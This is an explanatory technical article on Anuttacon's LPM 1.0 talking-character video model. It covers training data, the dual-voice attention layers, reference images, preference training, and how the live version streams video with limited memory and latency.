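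Developers can also record rare reactions deliberately. For Meta's *Seamless Interaction* dataset, Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues (2025) hired actors to improvise situations that seldom arise in a laboratory or that would be unethical to impose on ordinary participants, such as bullying. These scenes account for about 1,320 of the dataset's 4,065 hours. Acted distress may differ from real distress, but the recordings show both the speaker and the listener throughout.

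Anuttacon published no comparison of the model with and without the rebalancing, so its effect is unknown. Even after rebalancing, Base LPM sometimes produced nearly frozen listeners and needed a further stage of training to correct them.

### Captions without a timetable

The developers used an audio-video model to caption the clips in detail and tag them for movement, emotion, surroundings and camera work. They captioned both fixed-length clips and segments of one spoken sentence each, using the punctuation in a transcript to find the segments.

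Captions for listeners are deliberately less detailed and cover only what stays the same throughout the clip, such as the person's appearance, personality and relationship to the speaker. A caption might describe a reserved woman listening to her older brother, but would leave out that she frowns after two seconds and nods a second later.

The developers left timing out of the training captions so that LPM 1.0 would have to learn it from the sound. A live character has to react as soon as the user starts talking, which leaves no time for a language model to write a schedule of frowns and nods. If the captions had contained such schedules, the model could have taken its timing from them and relied little on the voice, and it would then have lacked its main cue in live use. ByteDance's researchers limited the use of exact poses in training OmniHuman-1 for a similar reason.

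### Picking reference images out of the footage

To teach Base LPM to use reference images, the developers paired training clips with other pictures of the same person, taken from the source videos.

One picture shows the person's overall appearance and surroundings. If it always came from the training clip, the model could learn to copy its pixels instead of learning what the person looks like. To avoid this, the developers chose frames at random from the longer source video, inside and outside the clip.

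Up to four more pictures show the body from different sides. To sort the frames, software estimated the directions in which the person and the camera were facing and measured the angle between them. This angle is 180 degrees when the person faces the camera directly and 0 degrees when their back is to it. The developers treated 155 degrees or more as a front view, 45 or less as a rear view, and anything in between as a left or right profile, so a person who turns just over 25 degrees away from the camera counts as being in profile.

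Another one to eight pictures show facial expressions. The developers used only videos of at least 1080p, so that teeth and wrinkles would be visible. A program searched the videos for eight types of expression, and the developers kept clips that contained at least two. Faces caught between expressions are easy to mislabel, so a Gemini 2.5 model checked each picture and corrected any wrong labels.

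### Where the videos came from

*LPM-1.0* names many of the programs that processed the footage but not the source of the footage. It mentions no video platform, film library or licence, doesn't identify Domain 1 and Domain 2, and doesn't state whether the people in the videos agreed to this use. The developers had to filter out logos, subtitles and watermarks, which suggests that at least some of the material had already been published or broadcast.

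Other teams have disclosed more. *SpeakerVid-5M* (2025) lists interviews, podcasts, news, educational videos and debates as the main sources of its 1,800 hours of dialogue, although a list of genres doesn't establish permission to use the footage either. The origins of Meta's data are much clearer. Agrawal and colleagues recorded 4,284 participants in ten US cities between June 2024 and May 2025, nearly all in person.

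Anuttacon's developers state that all the pictures and voices in their demonstrations are synthetic. This keeps real people out of the published videos, but it doesn't establish whether the people in the training footage gave consent. The developers also report filtering and sampling the data to reduce bias between demographic groups. They give no breakdown by age, ethnicity or language, so outsiders can't check how balanced the resulting data is or whose listening habits the model learned.

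## Base LPM: how sound, text and pictures steer the video

Anuttacon's developers built Base LPM on Wan2.1, a model that Alibaba's Wan Team released in February 2025. Anyone can download and adapt Wan2.1 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The Wan Team had trained it on billions of images and videos, so its image-to-video version could already turn a picture and a written description into a five-second clip. It could not take a voice as input. Anuttacon's developers trained it to respond to two voices at once and to work from several pictures of the same character.

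### What the developers kept, removed and added

The technical report *Wan* (2025) describes an encoder that compresses the first frame of a clip on its own and each following group of four frames into one latent frame. The network then groups each two-by-two square of latent positions into a token. At 832 by 480 pixels, a latent frame has 52 × 30, or 1,560, tokens. Base LPM generates 125 frames at a time, which is 5.2 seconds of video. If it uses Wan's settings, that makes 32 latent frames and 49,920 tokens.

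The tokens pass through 40 layers. In each layer, self-attention relates the video tokens to one another, cross-attention brings in text and sound, and a feed-forward network processes each token separately. The model also rescales its internal values according to how much noise remains, because early and late denoising steps require different work.

*LPM-1.0* gives the size of the starting model as 14 billion parameters in one place and 16 billion in another. Both figures are probably right. *WeLike2Party! In-Context Motion Transfer for Multi-Human Image Animation* (2026), which adapts the same model, counts 16.39 billion parameters in the version that Alibaba labels "14B". This version has an extra attention branch, which feeds every layer a summary of the input picture made by CLIP, an image-recognition network. Each token is a list of 5,120 numbers, according to Wan-AI's model card, *Wan2.1-I2V-14B-720P*.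 The branch adds a key matrix and a value matrix of that width to each of 40 layers, which comes to 2 × 5,120 × 5,120 × 40, or 2.1 billion parameters.

Anuttacon's developers removed the CLIP branch, which would leave about 14.3 billion parameters, then added 3 billion for sound, bringing the total to the 17 billion they report. Wan attaches the main image to the noisy video as extra channels, with a mask that marks which frames to keep. Base LPM simplifies this by turning every image into tokens in the same sequence as the video.

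### Two voices in alternating layers

*ECHO* (2026), a paper on interactive heads, notes that the earlier system INFP used separate tracks for the user's voice and the character's to switch between speaking and listening. Base LPM also separates the two voices, but in a much larger network. It connects the character's voice (speak audio) to the even-numbered layers and the user's voice (listen audio) to the odd-numbered ones, rather than connecting both to every layer.

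In every layer, the network computes a query from each video token:

Q = RMSNorm(W × h)

Here h is the token's list of numbers, W is a matrix of learned weights, and RMSNorm rescales the result to a standard size. The keys and values come from the sound, with S standing for speak audio and L for listen audio:

Even layers: Kₛ = Aₛ × S and Vₛ = Bₛ × S

Odd layers: Kₗ = Aₗ × L and Vₗ = Bₗ × L

The A and B matrices are also learned, and each voice has its own set. Suppose the character says "boat" while the user is laughing. In an even layer, the query of a token at the mouth matches the keys for the "b", and the token takes in values that training has linked to closed lips. In the next layer, the same token's query is compared with keys computed from the laugh. Each layer passes its results to the next, so by the last layer every token has drawn on both voices.

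Written directions reach every layer through a separate attention step. The network adds the two results together:

output = Oₜ × T + Oₐ × U

T is the result of attending to the text, and U is the result of attending to the sound. Each has its own output matrix, Oₜ for T and Oₐ for U. With a single shared matrix, a correction that improved lip-syncing could make the model follow written directions less closely. The developers expect separate matrices to reduce this interference.

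Alternating the two voices between layers halves the parameters needed for sound attention. Each layer has three new matrices, for keys, values and output. If all three are 5,120 by 5,120, then 40 layers need 3.1 billion parameters, which agrees with the reported 3 billion. Connecting both voices to every layer would take 6.3 billion. Alternating them makes the whole model only about 15% smaller, because most of its parameters aren't used for sound.

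The developers also argue that alternation improves the acting. Speaking mostly involves fast, local movements, while listening involves slower changes of posture and expression. They expect that giving each voice its own layers will lead the neighbouring parameters to specialise into "speak-tuned" and "listen-tuned" sub-networks.

No published experiment tests this. The usual test would be an ablation, in which engineers change one part of a model and measure the effect. For example, they could train a second version with both voices in every layer. The developers write that quality held up with half the parameters, but they give no figures. A clean split also seems unlikely, because every token passes through all 40 layers whichever voice is active. The odd-numbered layers help generate speech too.

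Other teams made different choices. Weng and colleagues compress each voice with its own network, then feed both into each layer of a smaller Wan model with 5 billion parameters. *AVTR-1* (September 2026), a system for live avatars, also gives the two voices separate paths, partly so that sound does not compete with past motion for the same attention. It adds a gate trained on who is speaking, because software never perfectly separates the voices in training footage.

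*Kandinsky S2V 1.0* (2026) handles only one voice, but it also connects the sound to only some of its layers, 13 in the 2-billion-parameter version and 18 in the 21-billion-parameter version. This makes it more plausible that a model doesn't need sound in every layer, but it isn't evidence for or against layers specialising in speaking or listening.

### Short windows for lips, longer ones for reactions

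Base LPM lets each video token attend only to speak audio from around the same time, because a token that could attend to the whole soundtrack might match the wrong sound. "Bob bought a boat", for example, has four "b" sounds, and the lips have to close for each one at the right moment. A latent frame covers four frames of video, or a sixth of a second, so viewers would notice an error of even one latent frame.

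The developers use a longer window for listen audio so that the character's reactions can reflect what the user has been talking about. If a user says, "My sister called from the hospital last night, and it's a girl," the last three words change the meaning of everything before them. A model that received only the sound of "girl" would have no basis for changing the character's worried look to a smile. The developers don't publish the length of either window.

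A longer window supplies more context, but many reactions can still suit the same words, a relationship that *Avatar Forcing* (2026) calls one-to-many.

Text has no time window, so every video token can attend to the whole written direction. Given "she looks down, then laughs", tokens in the first and last frames can attend to both actions, and the model has to infer their order from the wording.

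### How reference images join the video

Besides the main image, Base LPM can take one to eight pictures of facial expressions and one to four views of the body.

The encoder compresses each reference image the same way as the video, and the model appends the resulting tokens to the video's token sequence. The video tokens begin as noise, while the reference tokens remain clean throughout. Self-attention compares all the tokens with one another. When the character starts to smile, tokens around the mouth can match the smiling reference and pick up the shape of the teeth. Likewise, when the character turns around, tokens on the shirt can match the rear view and reproduce the logo on the back.

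This method requires no new parameters because the network already has the weights for comparing one part of a video with another. The developers rejected using a CLIP summary because it loses structural detail, and rejected a separate attention step between every frame and every reference because it would take too much computation.

LPM 1.0's method of using reference images also adds computation. If the reference images are the same size as the video frames, 12 of them add 18,720 tokens to a 480p clip, an increase of 37.5%. Because attention compares every token with every other, the number of comparisons rises by 89%.

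The network also has to keep the references apart. It encodes each token's position in time, height and width by rotating the numbers in its query and key, a method known as rotary position embedding, or RoPE. The match between two tokens then depends partly on the distance between them. If a smiling picture and a frowning one had the same position, the model could confuse their mouths. The developers avoid this by moving each reference to its own point on the time axis, beyond the end of the video:

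position = RoPE(t + oᵢ + sⱼ, h, w)

Here, t is the length of the video in latent frames, and h and w are the height and width coordinates. The shift oᵢ depends on whether the picture shows an expression or a view of the body, and sⱼ depends on which expression or view it shows.

The developers don't publish the shifts, but made-up values show how they work. Suppose the video has 32 latent frames, numbered 0 to 31, and oᵢ is 10 for expressions and 30 for body views. A smile with an sⱼ of 1 gets the time position 32 + 10 + 1 = 43, and a frown with an sⱼ of 2 gets 44. A rear view with an sⱼ of 1 gets 63. These numbers are only labels, so a position of 43 doesn't determine when the smile appears in the video.

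The developers tested the two kinds of reference image by changing only those inputs. With expression references, the character kept its distinctive smile, teeth and small facial movements. Without them, its overall appearance stayed mostly the same, but its expressions became more generic. With body views, the face and body were more stable as the character turned, and the logo on the back of the shirt stayed consistent.

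Both tests compare pictures without scoring them. The developers don't report how many characters they tried or how they chose the published examples. The picture labels in the body-view test describe the inputs and the successful videos, but don't mention any video made without the extra views. The tests show that references can help, and the mechanism gives good reason to expect this, but the size and reliability of the improvement are unknown.

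### Does LPM 1.0 need only one photo?

The Decoder wrote in its headline that the model generates video "from one photo", though its article explains that the model also receives pictures from other angles and with other expressions. One photo is enough, since the extra pictures are optional and most of the training clips came without them, but the developers normally use a set of pictures.

With only one photo, Base LPM has to invent whatever the photo doesn't show, such as the character's teeth, profile, back of the head or frown wrinkles. Each detail may look convincing, but the model can invent different teeth when the character smiles again three minutes later.

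The developers begin with a description of a character, generate a portrait from it, and generate the expression and body references as well. This works well for a fictional character because the pictures only have to match one another, not a real person's features, such as their teeth.

The same approach could turn a single photo of a real person into a full set of references if an image generator supplied the missing views. Fixing the invented details in advance would make them more consistent but not more accurate, so someone who knew the person might notice the wrong smile every time. A faithful video of a real person requires real pictures of the details it shows.

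### From speech to conversation

The developers trained Base LPM on 1.7 trillion tokens from tens of millions of clips. At 49,920 tokens per 480p clip, that would be about 34 million clips of 5.2 seconds. *Wan* reports that the original model was also trained on trillions of tokens. If the two teams count tokens similarly, Anuttacon's additional training was extensive.

The developers first trained the connections for speak audio, using clips of people speaking or silent, and left most of the existing parameters for text and self-attention unchanged. They set the new value matrices to zero at the start. Attention averages the values these matrices produce, so the sound connections initially had no effect on the video. Training then gradually increased the voice's influence, which protected the picture quality that Wan had already learned.

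The developers next added the connections for listen audio, again starting from zero. Each training batch had a balanced mix of speaking and listening clips, which should keep the model from losing its lip-syncing while it learns to react. They then gradually combined speech, silence, listening and full conversations with both voices.

Throughout training, they also prepared the model for classifier-free guidance, a common way to strengthen the effect of an input. Engineers leave out the text or sound in some training examples, so the network learns to work both with and without it. During generation, it makes both estimates, and the software exaggerates the difference:

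guided estimate = without + scale × (with − without)

Suppose one number describes how far the corners of the mouth rise. The model estimates 0.2 without the direction "smiles" and 0.3 with it. At a scale of 5, which *WeLike2Party! In-Context Motion Transfer for Multi-Human Image Animation* uses for text, the guided estimate is 0.2 + 5 × 0.1 = 0.7, a much clearer smile. The drawback is that every denoising step needs at least two passes through the network. Anuttacon's developers don't publish the scale they use for LPM 1.0.

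From the first training stage onward, every clip came with a picture of the person's overall appearance. The developers added expression and body references later, once the model had learned to follow sound. Only 30% of clips included them, because footage that supplied both kinds was scarce. The model also learned from this mixture to work with whatever pictures a user has.

### Preparing the model to continue its own video

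A long video consists of many short pieces, and each piece after the first starts from frames the model generated, whereas in training it started from real ones. To reduce the effect of this mismatch, called exposure bias, the developers supplied a clean picture of the character with each clip, both in training and in use.

The encoder causes another difference because it compresses the first frame of a clip separately, whereas each later latent frame covers four video frames and depends on earlier ones. A continuation begins in the middle of a video, so it has no separately compressed first frame.

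The developers therefore removed the first two to five latent frames from some training clips. If they removed three, for example, the clip began with the latent frame that covers frames 10 to 13, much as a continuation would. This taught the model to start from an ordinary latent frame.

### Choosing better performances

After this training, when a speaking character in Base LPM's videos made fast or large movements, its hands could still bend unnaturally or lose fingers, and its lips sometimes fell out of sync with the voice. When a character listened, the video was sometimes almost frozen.

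More training of the same kind was unlikely to solve either problem. A missing finger changes little of a clip's data, and a still face is close to the average of many possible reactions, so neither produces a large error when the network learns to reconstruct real footage. The developers turned to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of results in which one is preferred to the other.

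They generated several videos from the same inputs, starting each from different noise, and assessed them on several qualities. A video counted as the winner only if it was better in at least one quality and no worse in any other. With made-up scores out of 5, the rule works like this:

| Video | Hands and limbs | Lip-syncing | Lively movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3 |
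| C | 5 | 3 | 5 |

A beats B because its hands are better and everything else is equal. C has the highest total score, but its lip-syncing is worse, so it doesn't beat A or B. The model can therefore learn only from the pair of A and B.

DPO then trains the model to favour the winner over the loser more strongly than a frozen copy from before this stage does. The model can learn from a fixed set of pairs, which takes less work than generating and judging new videos throughout training. The developers also kept some flow-matching training to stop the colours from shifting.

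The strict rule keeps the model from learning to improve one aspect of the video at the expense of another, such as hands at the expense of lips. But it also discards some useful judgments. People might well prefer a lively listener with a slightly awkward hand to a perfect but motionless one, but the rule excludes that pair. This matters most for listening, where more movement also creates more chances for visible errors.

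The developers report fewer deformed hands, better lip-syncing and more varied listening behavior after DPO. They don't publish before-and-after scores, or say how many preference pairs they used or whether people or software judged them. Their later tests still found that hands deteriorated in longer conversations.

### From five seconds to ten minutes

To make an offline video, the developers first prepare the portrait and the references. A speech synthesiser reads the character's lines to produce the speak audio, and a recording of the other person supplies the listen audio. Muting one track makes the character only speak or only listen. A large language model then receives the character description, the pictures and the content of the audio, and writes an instruction in the style of the training captions for every 125 frames.

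Base LPM trained on clips of three to eight seconds, so it generates a longer video as a series of overlapping chunks. Each new chunk starts from the last latent frames of the previous one. Where the two overlap, the software gradually fades from the old version to the new:

blended value = (1 − a) × old + a × new

The weight a rises from 0 to 1 across the overlap. If a value is 0.4 in the old chunk and 0.6 in the new one, the blended value is 0.5 halfway through. Blending hides small differences at the join, such as a slight change in brightness, but it wouldn't hide large ones. Averaging two different hand positions, for example, produces a ghostly double hand. Starting the new chunk from the end of the old one makes large differences less likely.

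The developers don't publish the length of the overlap. If it were one second, each chunk after the first would add 4.2 seconds, and a ten-minute video would take about 143 chunks. Blending smooths each join but can't stop drift. The reference images address drift because every chunk can attend to the same original pictures, however long the video runs. The developers report that Base LPM can make about ten minutes of video without visible loss of quality, but they give no measurements of how the picture changes over time.

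Base LPM can't hold a live conversation, even though it generates the chunks in order. It needs the sound for all 5.2 seconds of a chunk before it can generate the first frame. The language model also needs the content of that sound to write its directions. A user who asked a question would wait more than five seconds for any visible reaction, no matter how fast the computer was.

Generating the video on a real computer adds much more delay. Wan-AI reports that the smallest Wan2.1 model, with 1.3 billion parameters, takes about four minutes to make five seconds of 480p video on an RTX 4090 without special optimisation. That is about 48 times as long as the video lasts, and Base LPM has 13 times as many parameters. Data-centre chips would shorten this computing time but not the rest of the delay.

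## Online LPM: making the model run live without drifting

Online LPM has to generate each moment of video without access to future audio, and continue from its own imperfect video for as long as the conversation lasts. The developers warn that small errors can build up until colours become oversaturated, the face changes or the body loses its structure.

Later work suggests that a live model loses more quality from errors in its own earlier output than from not having the upcoming speech. *BASE* (2026) describes a live system that generates an avatar's body movements rather than video. It attributes the quality the system still lost in live use to errors in the movement already generated, not to the missing speech. The developers therefore distorted the earlier movement during training, for example by speeding it up as much as 1.4 times, so that the system would learn to continue from imperfect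 movement.

*Clean Forcing* (2026) measured such errors in three video models. The researchers gave each model the same partly denoised frames twice, once with clean earlier frames and once with earlier frames it had generated itself. When they repeated this with different random noise, about 95% of the difference between the model's two estimates stayed the same. The models also made clean clips when they generated a whole clip at once, so a lack of capacity didn't explain the drift. This is good news for a system like Online LPM, because training can correct a consistent error but not a random one.

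### Sound in three-second windows

For Base LPM, an encoder network processes all of the sound at once. For Online LPM, the encoder processes three seconds at a time, two that it has already processed and one that is new, and then moves forward by one second. To generate the video from 0:10 to 0:11, for example, it takes the sound from 0:08 to 0:11. For the next second of video, it takes the sound from 0:09 to 0:12.

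The overlap matters because a one-second piece of sound often starts in the middle of a word. If a boundary cuts "boat" after the "b", an encoder that received only the new piece would process "oat" without the "b". Its output and the character's mouth could then jump at the boundary. Two seconds of earlier sound supply the missing context, and the window's fixed length keeps the amount of computation the same for every chunk.

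The window doesn't help Online LPM anticipate a word that begins just after the window ends. People start to close their lips before a "b" is audible, but if the "b" falls in the next second, the model has no sound from which to predict it.

The short audio window may harm the character's reactions more than its lip movements. "My sister called from the hospital last night, and it's a girl" takes about four seconds to say, so the first words have left the window by the time the last ones arrive. The developers don't explain whether video tokens can still attend to sound from earlier windows. If they can't, the model can only pick up the worrying start of the sentence from the character's changing expression.

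Sound encoded in short windows differs from sound encoded all at once, so the developers fine-tuned the base model on 600,000 samples prepared in the live format, or about 830 hours if each sample lasts five seconds. They report that this made live generation much more stable and preserved the model's response to sound, but they publish no scores. Written directions needed no extra training because they change less often than sound, and one direction can remain valid for many chunks.

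### A backbone for motion and a refiner for detail

To run live, Online LPM denoises each chunk in three steps instead of dozens. This leaves little chance to correct a mistake in one chunk before the next chunk builds on it.

According to the developers, the classifier-free guidance that sharpens the pictures from Base LPM, the teacher model, also narrows the range of videos it produces. Small errors in the student's earlier frames can easily take it outside that range, where the teacher's output is not a good example of how to continue.

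A single fast network would have to stay stable when continuing from flawed frames and also reproduce the teacher's fine detail. These goals conflict because copying detail closely from earlier frames keeps a face sharp and consistent but also copies their errors. Relying less on those frames limits the errors but leaves the network with less information about eyelashes, teeth and skin.

The developers therefore used two networks, a backbone that keeps the movement from drifting and a refiner that restores the detail. Both use Base LPM's 17-billion-parameter design, except that tokens in a chunk can attend to one another, to earlier chunks and to the reference images, but not to later chunks.

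For each chunk, the backbone starts from pure noise and produces a rough version of the video in two steps. The software then mixes some noise back in, and the refiner removes it in a single step. The added noise hides much of the rough version's fine detail, including its flaws, but leaves the broad layout recognisable, so the refiner can fill in the detail again.

The two networks also attend to different versions of the past, a noisy one for the backbone and a clean one for the refiner. Suppose one number in the latent should be 0.50, but an error in the previous chunk has raised it to 0.53. If the noisy history is half video and half noise, the error shrinks to 0.015, while the noise typically shifts the number by about 0.5 in either direction. The backbone can barely detect the error at that one position, so it is unlikely to copy it. Noise is less effective against a shift across the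 whole face, such as a darker skin tone, because the backbone can detect the shift by averaging over thousands of positions.

Later experiments by other teams support the general idea. In *In-Context Forcing*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that a model given clean earlier frames attended mainly to neighbouring areas of those frames and copied local patterns from them, which weakened the movement. They argue that early denoising steps mainly need rough guidance on layout and motion, while later steps need precise detail. LPM 1.0 divides the work between its backbone and refiner in the same way.

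The best amount of noise is less clear. Yang and colleagues found that giving past frames as much noise as the current ones hid too much and made the video less consistent. In *Rethinking Streaming Video Diffusion Model*, Zhang (2026) found that the same arrangement scored 85.24 on VBench, a standard set of tests for generated video, compared with 84.45 for a clean history. A history that became cleaner further back in time scored highest, at 85.60. Zhang started all three versions from the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, so the comparison is fair, but the differences are small. Anuttacon's developers don't publish the noise levels they used.

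They also haven't published a comparison of their two networks with a single network that uses the same number of steps. Their explanation of why one network would struggle is plausible, but nobody outside the company can tell how much the second network improves the video.

### Four stages of training

The developers trained the backbone in three stages and the refiner in a fourth. They started the backbone on a simpler task than generating video to be compared with the teacher's, because an untrained backbone produces such poor video that the comparison gives unstable guidance.

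**Stage 1: copy the teacher's path.** The developers ran Base LPM from random noise to finished video and saved the latents at the noise levels that Online LPM would later use. The backbone learned to predict the finished video from the noisier versions:

loss = average of ‖G(xₜ, t) − x₀‖²

Here G is the backbone, xₜ is the teacher's partly denoised video at noise level t, and x₀ is the finished video. The double bars measure the total difference between the prediction and x₀. Each chunk in a clip can have its own noise level, but earlier chunks are never noisier than later ones, much as in live generation. Yin and colleagues had used the same kind of warm-up for CausVid.

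*Causal Forcing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that this warm-up has a built-in flaw when the teacher can use future frames and the student can't. Suppose two of the teacher's videos look identical up to the end of a chunk, but the next word begins with "b" in one and "a" in the other. The lips are already closing for the "b", so the value for mouth opening is 0.1, while for the "a" it is 0.7. The student receives the same input in both cases, so it minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0.4, which fits neither word. Over a whole picture, such averages look blurred.

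The team also tested whether distribution matching could repair the damage later. They started with a student that already worked in a few steps, so its only remaining disadvantage was that it couldn't use future frames. After distribution matching, it was still clearly worse than one that could. So they trained a teacher that uses only past frames and had the student copy its path instead. The resulting model scored 19.3% higher than Self Forcing on the amount of movement and 16.7% higher on following instructions.

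Online LPM's first stage copies a teacher that uses future frames, so the objection applies to it in principle. But Zhu and colleagues tested models that generate video from text and have no separate refiner. Online LPM's later stages may remove more of the blur than theirs did, but Anuttacon doesn't report video quality after each stage.

**Stage 2: match the teacher's distribution on the teacher's data.** The developers took finished videos from Base LPM, added fresh noise and had the backbone restore them. Distribution matching then pushed the results toward the kinds of video that the teacher makes, instead of toward an average:

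loss = DMD(G(noise(x₀, t), t)) + w × LPIPS(G(noise(x₀, t), t), x₀)

DMD is the distribution matching loss. The developers found that using it alone could cause mode collapse, where the student produces only a few kinds of result, such as the same expression for every voice. They therefore added LPIPS, which measures how different two images look by comparing features extracted by an image-recognition network. LPIPS penalizes differences between each result and one particular teacher video, and the weight w determines how strongly. Because the inputs still come from the teacher, this stage doesn't yet expose the backbone to its own mistakes.

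**Stage 3: match the distribution on the backbone's own output.** The backbone now generated a video chunk by chunk, as it does in live use. The developers added noise to this video, y, and trained the backbone on the result:

loss = DMD(G(noise(y, t), t))

This stage addresses exposure bias by training the backbone to recover from errors it has actually made, as in Huang and colleagues' Self Forcing. It drops the LPIPS term, presumably because there is no teacher video showing the correct continuation of the student's mistakes.

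The noisy history can't replace this practice. *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling* (2025) found that simulating generation errors in the past frames during training reduced drift more than adding plain noise.

According to Zhang, developers usually leave such practice until late in training because distribution matching may give only a weak signal while the model's output is still far from the teacher's. Regression would pair badly corrupted history with a perfect target, which teaches the model an unhelpful pattern. Zhang compares the early stages to instruction and the later ones to correcting the model's own work.

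**Stage 4: train the refiner.** The refiner began as a copy of the trained backbone. The developers had the backbone generate videos, added noise at a fixed level, T₂, and trained the refiner, R, to produce the final version in one step:

loss = DMD(R(noise(y, T₂), T₂))

This stage addresses the flaws and missing detail that remain in the backbone's video. The refiner trains on the backbone's output, so it learns to correct the same kinds of error that it has to correct during a conversation. Training on noisy versions of the teacher's videos would have taught it to restore pictures that were good to begin with.

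Other developers disagree about whether to train in sequence. *OmniMate* (2026), a later avatar system, also trains its student to copy a teacher's path first, then uses distribution matching on the student's own output. *Avatar-Forever* (2026) argues that such sequences mix two goals, speed and resistance to drift, so that each stage depends on the one before and the goals can interfere. Its developers train for the two goals in parallel. Anuttacon's design leaves detail to a second network, but its backbone still has to learn both to work in two steps and to resist drift.

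### Five seconds of memory

Online LPM can't keep its whole history. If it uses the same encoder and layer sizes as Wan2.1, one second of 480p video has 9,360 tokens. Their keys and values would take about 7.7 gigabytes at two bytes per number. A 45-minute conversation would need about 20.7 terabytes for each of the two networks, and every new chunk would take longer to generate than the last.

Most systems that generate video in sequence therefore limit how far back attention can reach. *The Past Frames the Future* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such systems, points out that the model can then use older information only if recent frames still contain it or the system stores it separately.

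Online LPM keeps the first three chunks of the video in its context permanently and replaces the recent ones as it goes. The developers describe a context of five chunks, made up of the three fixed chunks, a sliding window of two and the current chunk, which adds up only if the window includes the current chunk. On that reading, the model generates the 601st second of a conversation by attending to seconds 1, 2, 3, 600 and 601, along with the reference images. The developers trained Online LPM on five-second clips, so the context never becomes longer than it was in training.

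The fixed chunks, which the developers call sink tokens, come from early in the video, when few errors had accumulated. If the character's skin has darkened slightly by second 600, the model can still attend to the original tone in seconds 1 to 3. The technique comes from language models, where keeping the first few tokens of a long text makes the output more stable. Several video systems use a similar method. *Rolling Forcing* keeps three early latent frames, which is half a second at Online LPM's frame rate, and OmniMate keeps a reference chunk, the first chunk and two neighbouring ones.

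The rotations in the queries and keys make attention depend on distance in time. After ten minutes, the opening chunks would be about 3,600 latent frames from the current one, much farther than any two frames in a five-second training clip. Online LPM therefore stores the keys before rotation and rotates them for each new chunk according to their place in the current window. A frame from second 3 can then have a position just before one from second 600. This also saves computation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess the earlier video whenever the window moves.

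Renumbering keeps the distances in time similar to those in training, but the content can still differ. In a training clip, the fourth second directly follows the third, whereas in a long conversation the character may have leaned forward, turned or changed expression many times between second 3 and second 600. *Rolling Sink* (2026) attributes drift beyond the training length to a memory that no longer resembles the ones in training. *In-Distribution Forcing for Long Video Generation at Test Time* (2026) identifies one way this happens. The model computes each stored key and value while attending to the chunks then in its window, and after the training length these are combinations that never occurred in training. Anuttacon's developers don't report training on such combinations.

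The small window also causes forgetting. Suppose a character picks up a blue cup in the fourth minute and lowers it out of view for three seconds. When the hand comes back up, neither the opening chunks nor the previous second shows the cup, so the model must generate it from whatever the written directions contain. The cup may return in a different colour, or the hand may be empty. The character's face is much less likely to change, because the reference images and the opening chunks always show it.

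Permanent anchors can also hinder a change the user wants. If the character takes off a jacket, three of the five seconds in memory still show the jacket. The developers don't report how often the model forgets objects or brings back discarded ones.

### Why the video keeps up but the character reacts late

Each one-second chunk passes through the backbone, the refiner and the decoder. The developers report about 700 milliseconds for the backbone, 700 for the refiner and 180 for the decoder, a total of 1.58 seconds. If the system finished each chunk before starting the next, it would fall almost 35 seconds behind in every minute of conversation.

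Instead, the three parts work at the same time on different chunks, like stations on an assembly line. While the refiner works on one second of video, the backbone generates the next. At full speed, the first three chunks would go through like this:

| Chunk | Backbone | Refiner | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–0.70 s | 0.70–1.40 s | 1.40–1.58 s |
| 2 | 0.70–1.40 s | 1.40–2.10 s | 2.10–2.28 s |
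| 3 | 1.40–2.10 s | 2.10–2.80 s | 2.80–2.98 s |

After the first chunk, a new one is ready every 0.70 seconds, which is how long the slowest parts of the system take. The first chunk plays from 1.58 to 2.58 seconds, and the second is ready 0.3 seconds before the first ends, at 2.28. The system could generate about 34 frames per second, well above the 24 it needs.

This overlap is possible because the backbone keeps a separate history of its own rough output and can start the next chunk from it immediately. Zhang notes that when each new chunk needs a fully denoised version of the previous one, it has to wait for all of the previous chunk's denoising steps. If Online LPM's backbone had to wait for the refiner's finished video, the two networks would run one after the other and need 1.4 seconds for each second of video.

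The refiner takes 700 milliseconds per chunk, the same as the backbone, although it runs only one step and the backbone runs two. The developers report that one pass through a 17-billion-parameter network takes about 350 milliseconds per chunk, so the refiner probably makes a second pass to store a clean history. *Connected Self Forcing* (2026) describes how models of this type send each finished chunk through the network once more to compute clean keys and values for later use. Anuttacon's developers don't confirm that the refiner does this.

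Overlapping the work lets the system make more video per second, but each chunk still takes at least 1.58 seconds to reach the screen after its generation starts.

When the character is listening, Online LPM also has to wait for a full second of new sound before it can start each chunk. If a user starts laughing at the beginning of that second, the character's answering smile would appear about 2.6 seconds later, compared with about 1.6 seconds for a laugh at the very end. These figures are calculated from the reported timings, not measured, and they leave out network delay and any video waiting to be played.

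A spoken reply also has to wait for the voice system. If that system takes half a second to supply enough speech for the first chunk, and the backbone can start immediately, the character begins to speak on screen after about 2.1 seconds. If the backbone has just started another chunk, the reply can start up to a second later.

### What happens when the user interrupts

Suppose a character is explaining a recipe and the user says "wait". The system has to stop the reply without making the character jump to a different pose. To do this, it stores the visual history, which keeps the face, clothes and position continuous, separately from the encoded sound and text, which it can replace at any time. After an interruption, it keeps the visual history, drops the rest of the recipe and supplies the user's voice as listen audio.

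The new input still takes effect only at the next chunk, because changing the audio mid-chunk could give the refiner different audio from what the backbone used, and the lips might match neither.

Suppose the backbone starts a chunk on every full second, and the user says "wait" 20.2 seconds into the conversation. The chunk that began at 20.0 continues with the recipe. The next chunk begins at 21.0 with the new inputs and reaches the screen at 22.58, so the character keeps explaining for almost 2.4 seconds after the interruption. If the user speaks at 20.9, the delay is about 1.7 seconds. Both figures assume the voice system recognises the interruption immediately.

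To limit any further delay, the developers let the system run only slightly ahead of playback. They don't publish how far ahead.

When the user interrupts, the voice can stop much sooner than the picture, and in the video already generated the lips are still forming the old words. The system can keep playing the old sound until that video ends, so the character talks over the user, or it can cut the sound at once, so the mouth moves silently. The developers write that sound and picture stay synchronised but don't explain which approach they use after an interruption.

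### Missing hardware and response figures

The developers use three measurements to judge whether the system is ready for live use: the time per chunk, the sustained speed and the time to first response. They publish the time per chunk, from which the sustained speed can be calculated, but not the time to first response. Of the three, the time to first response is closest to what a user would notice, since it covers the whole delay between speaking and receiving a reaction.

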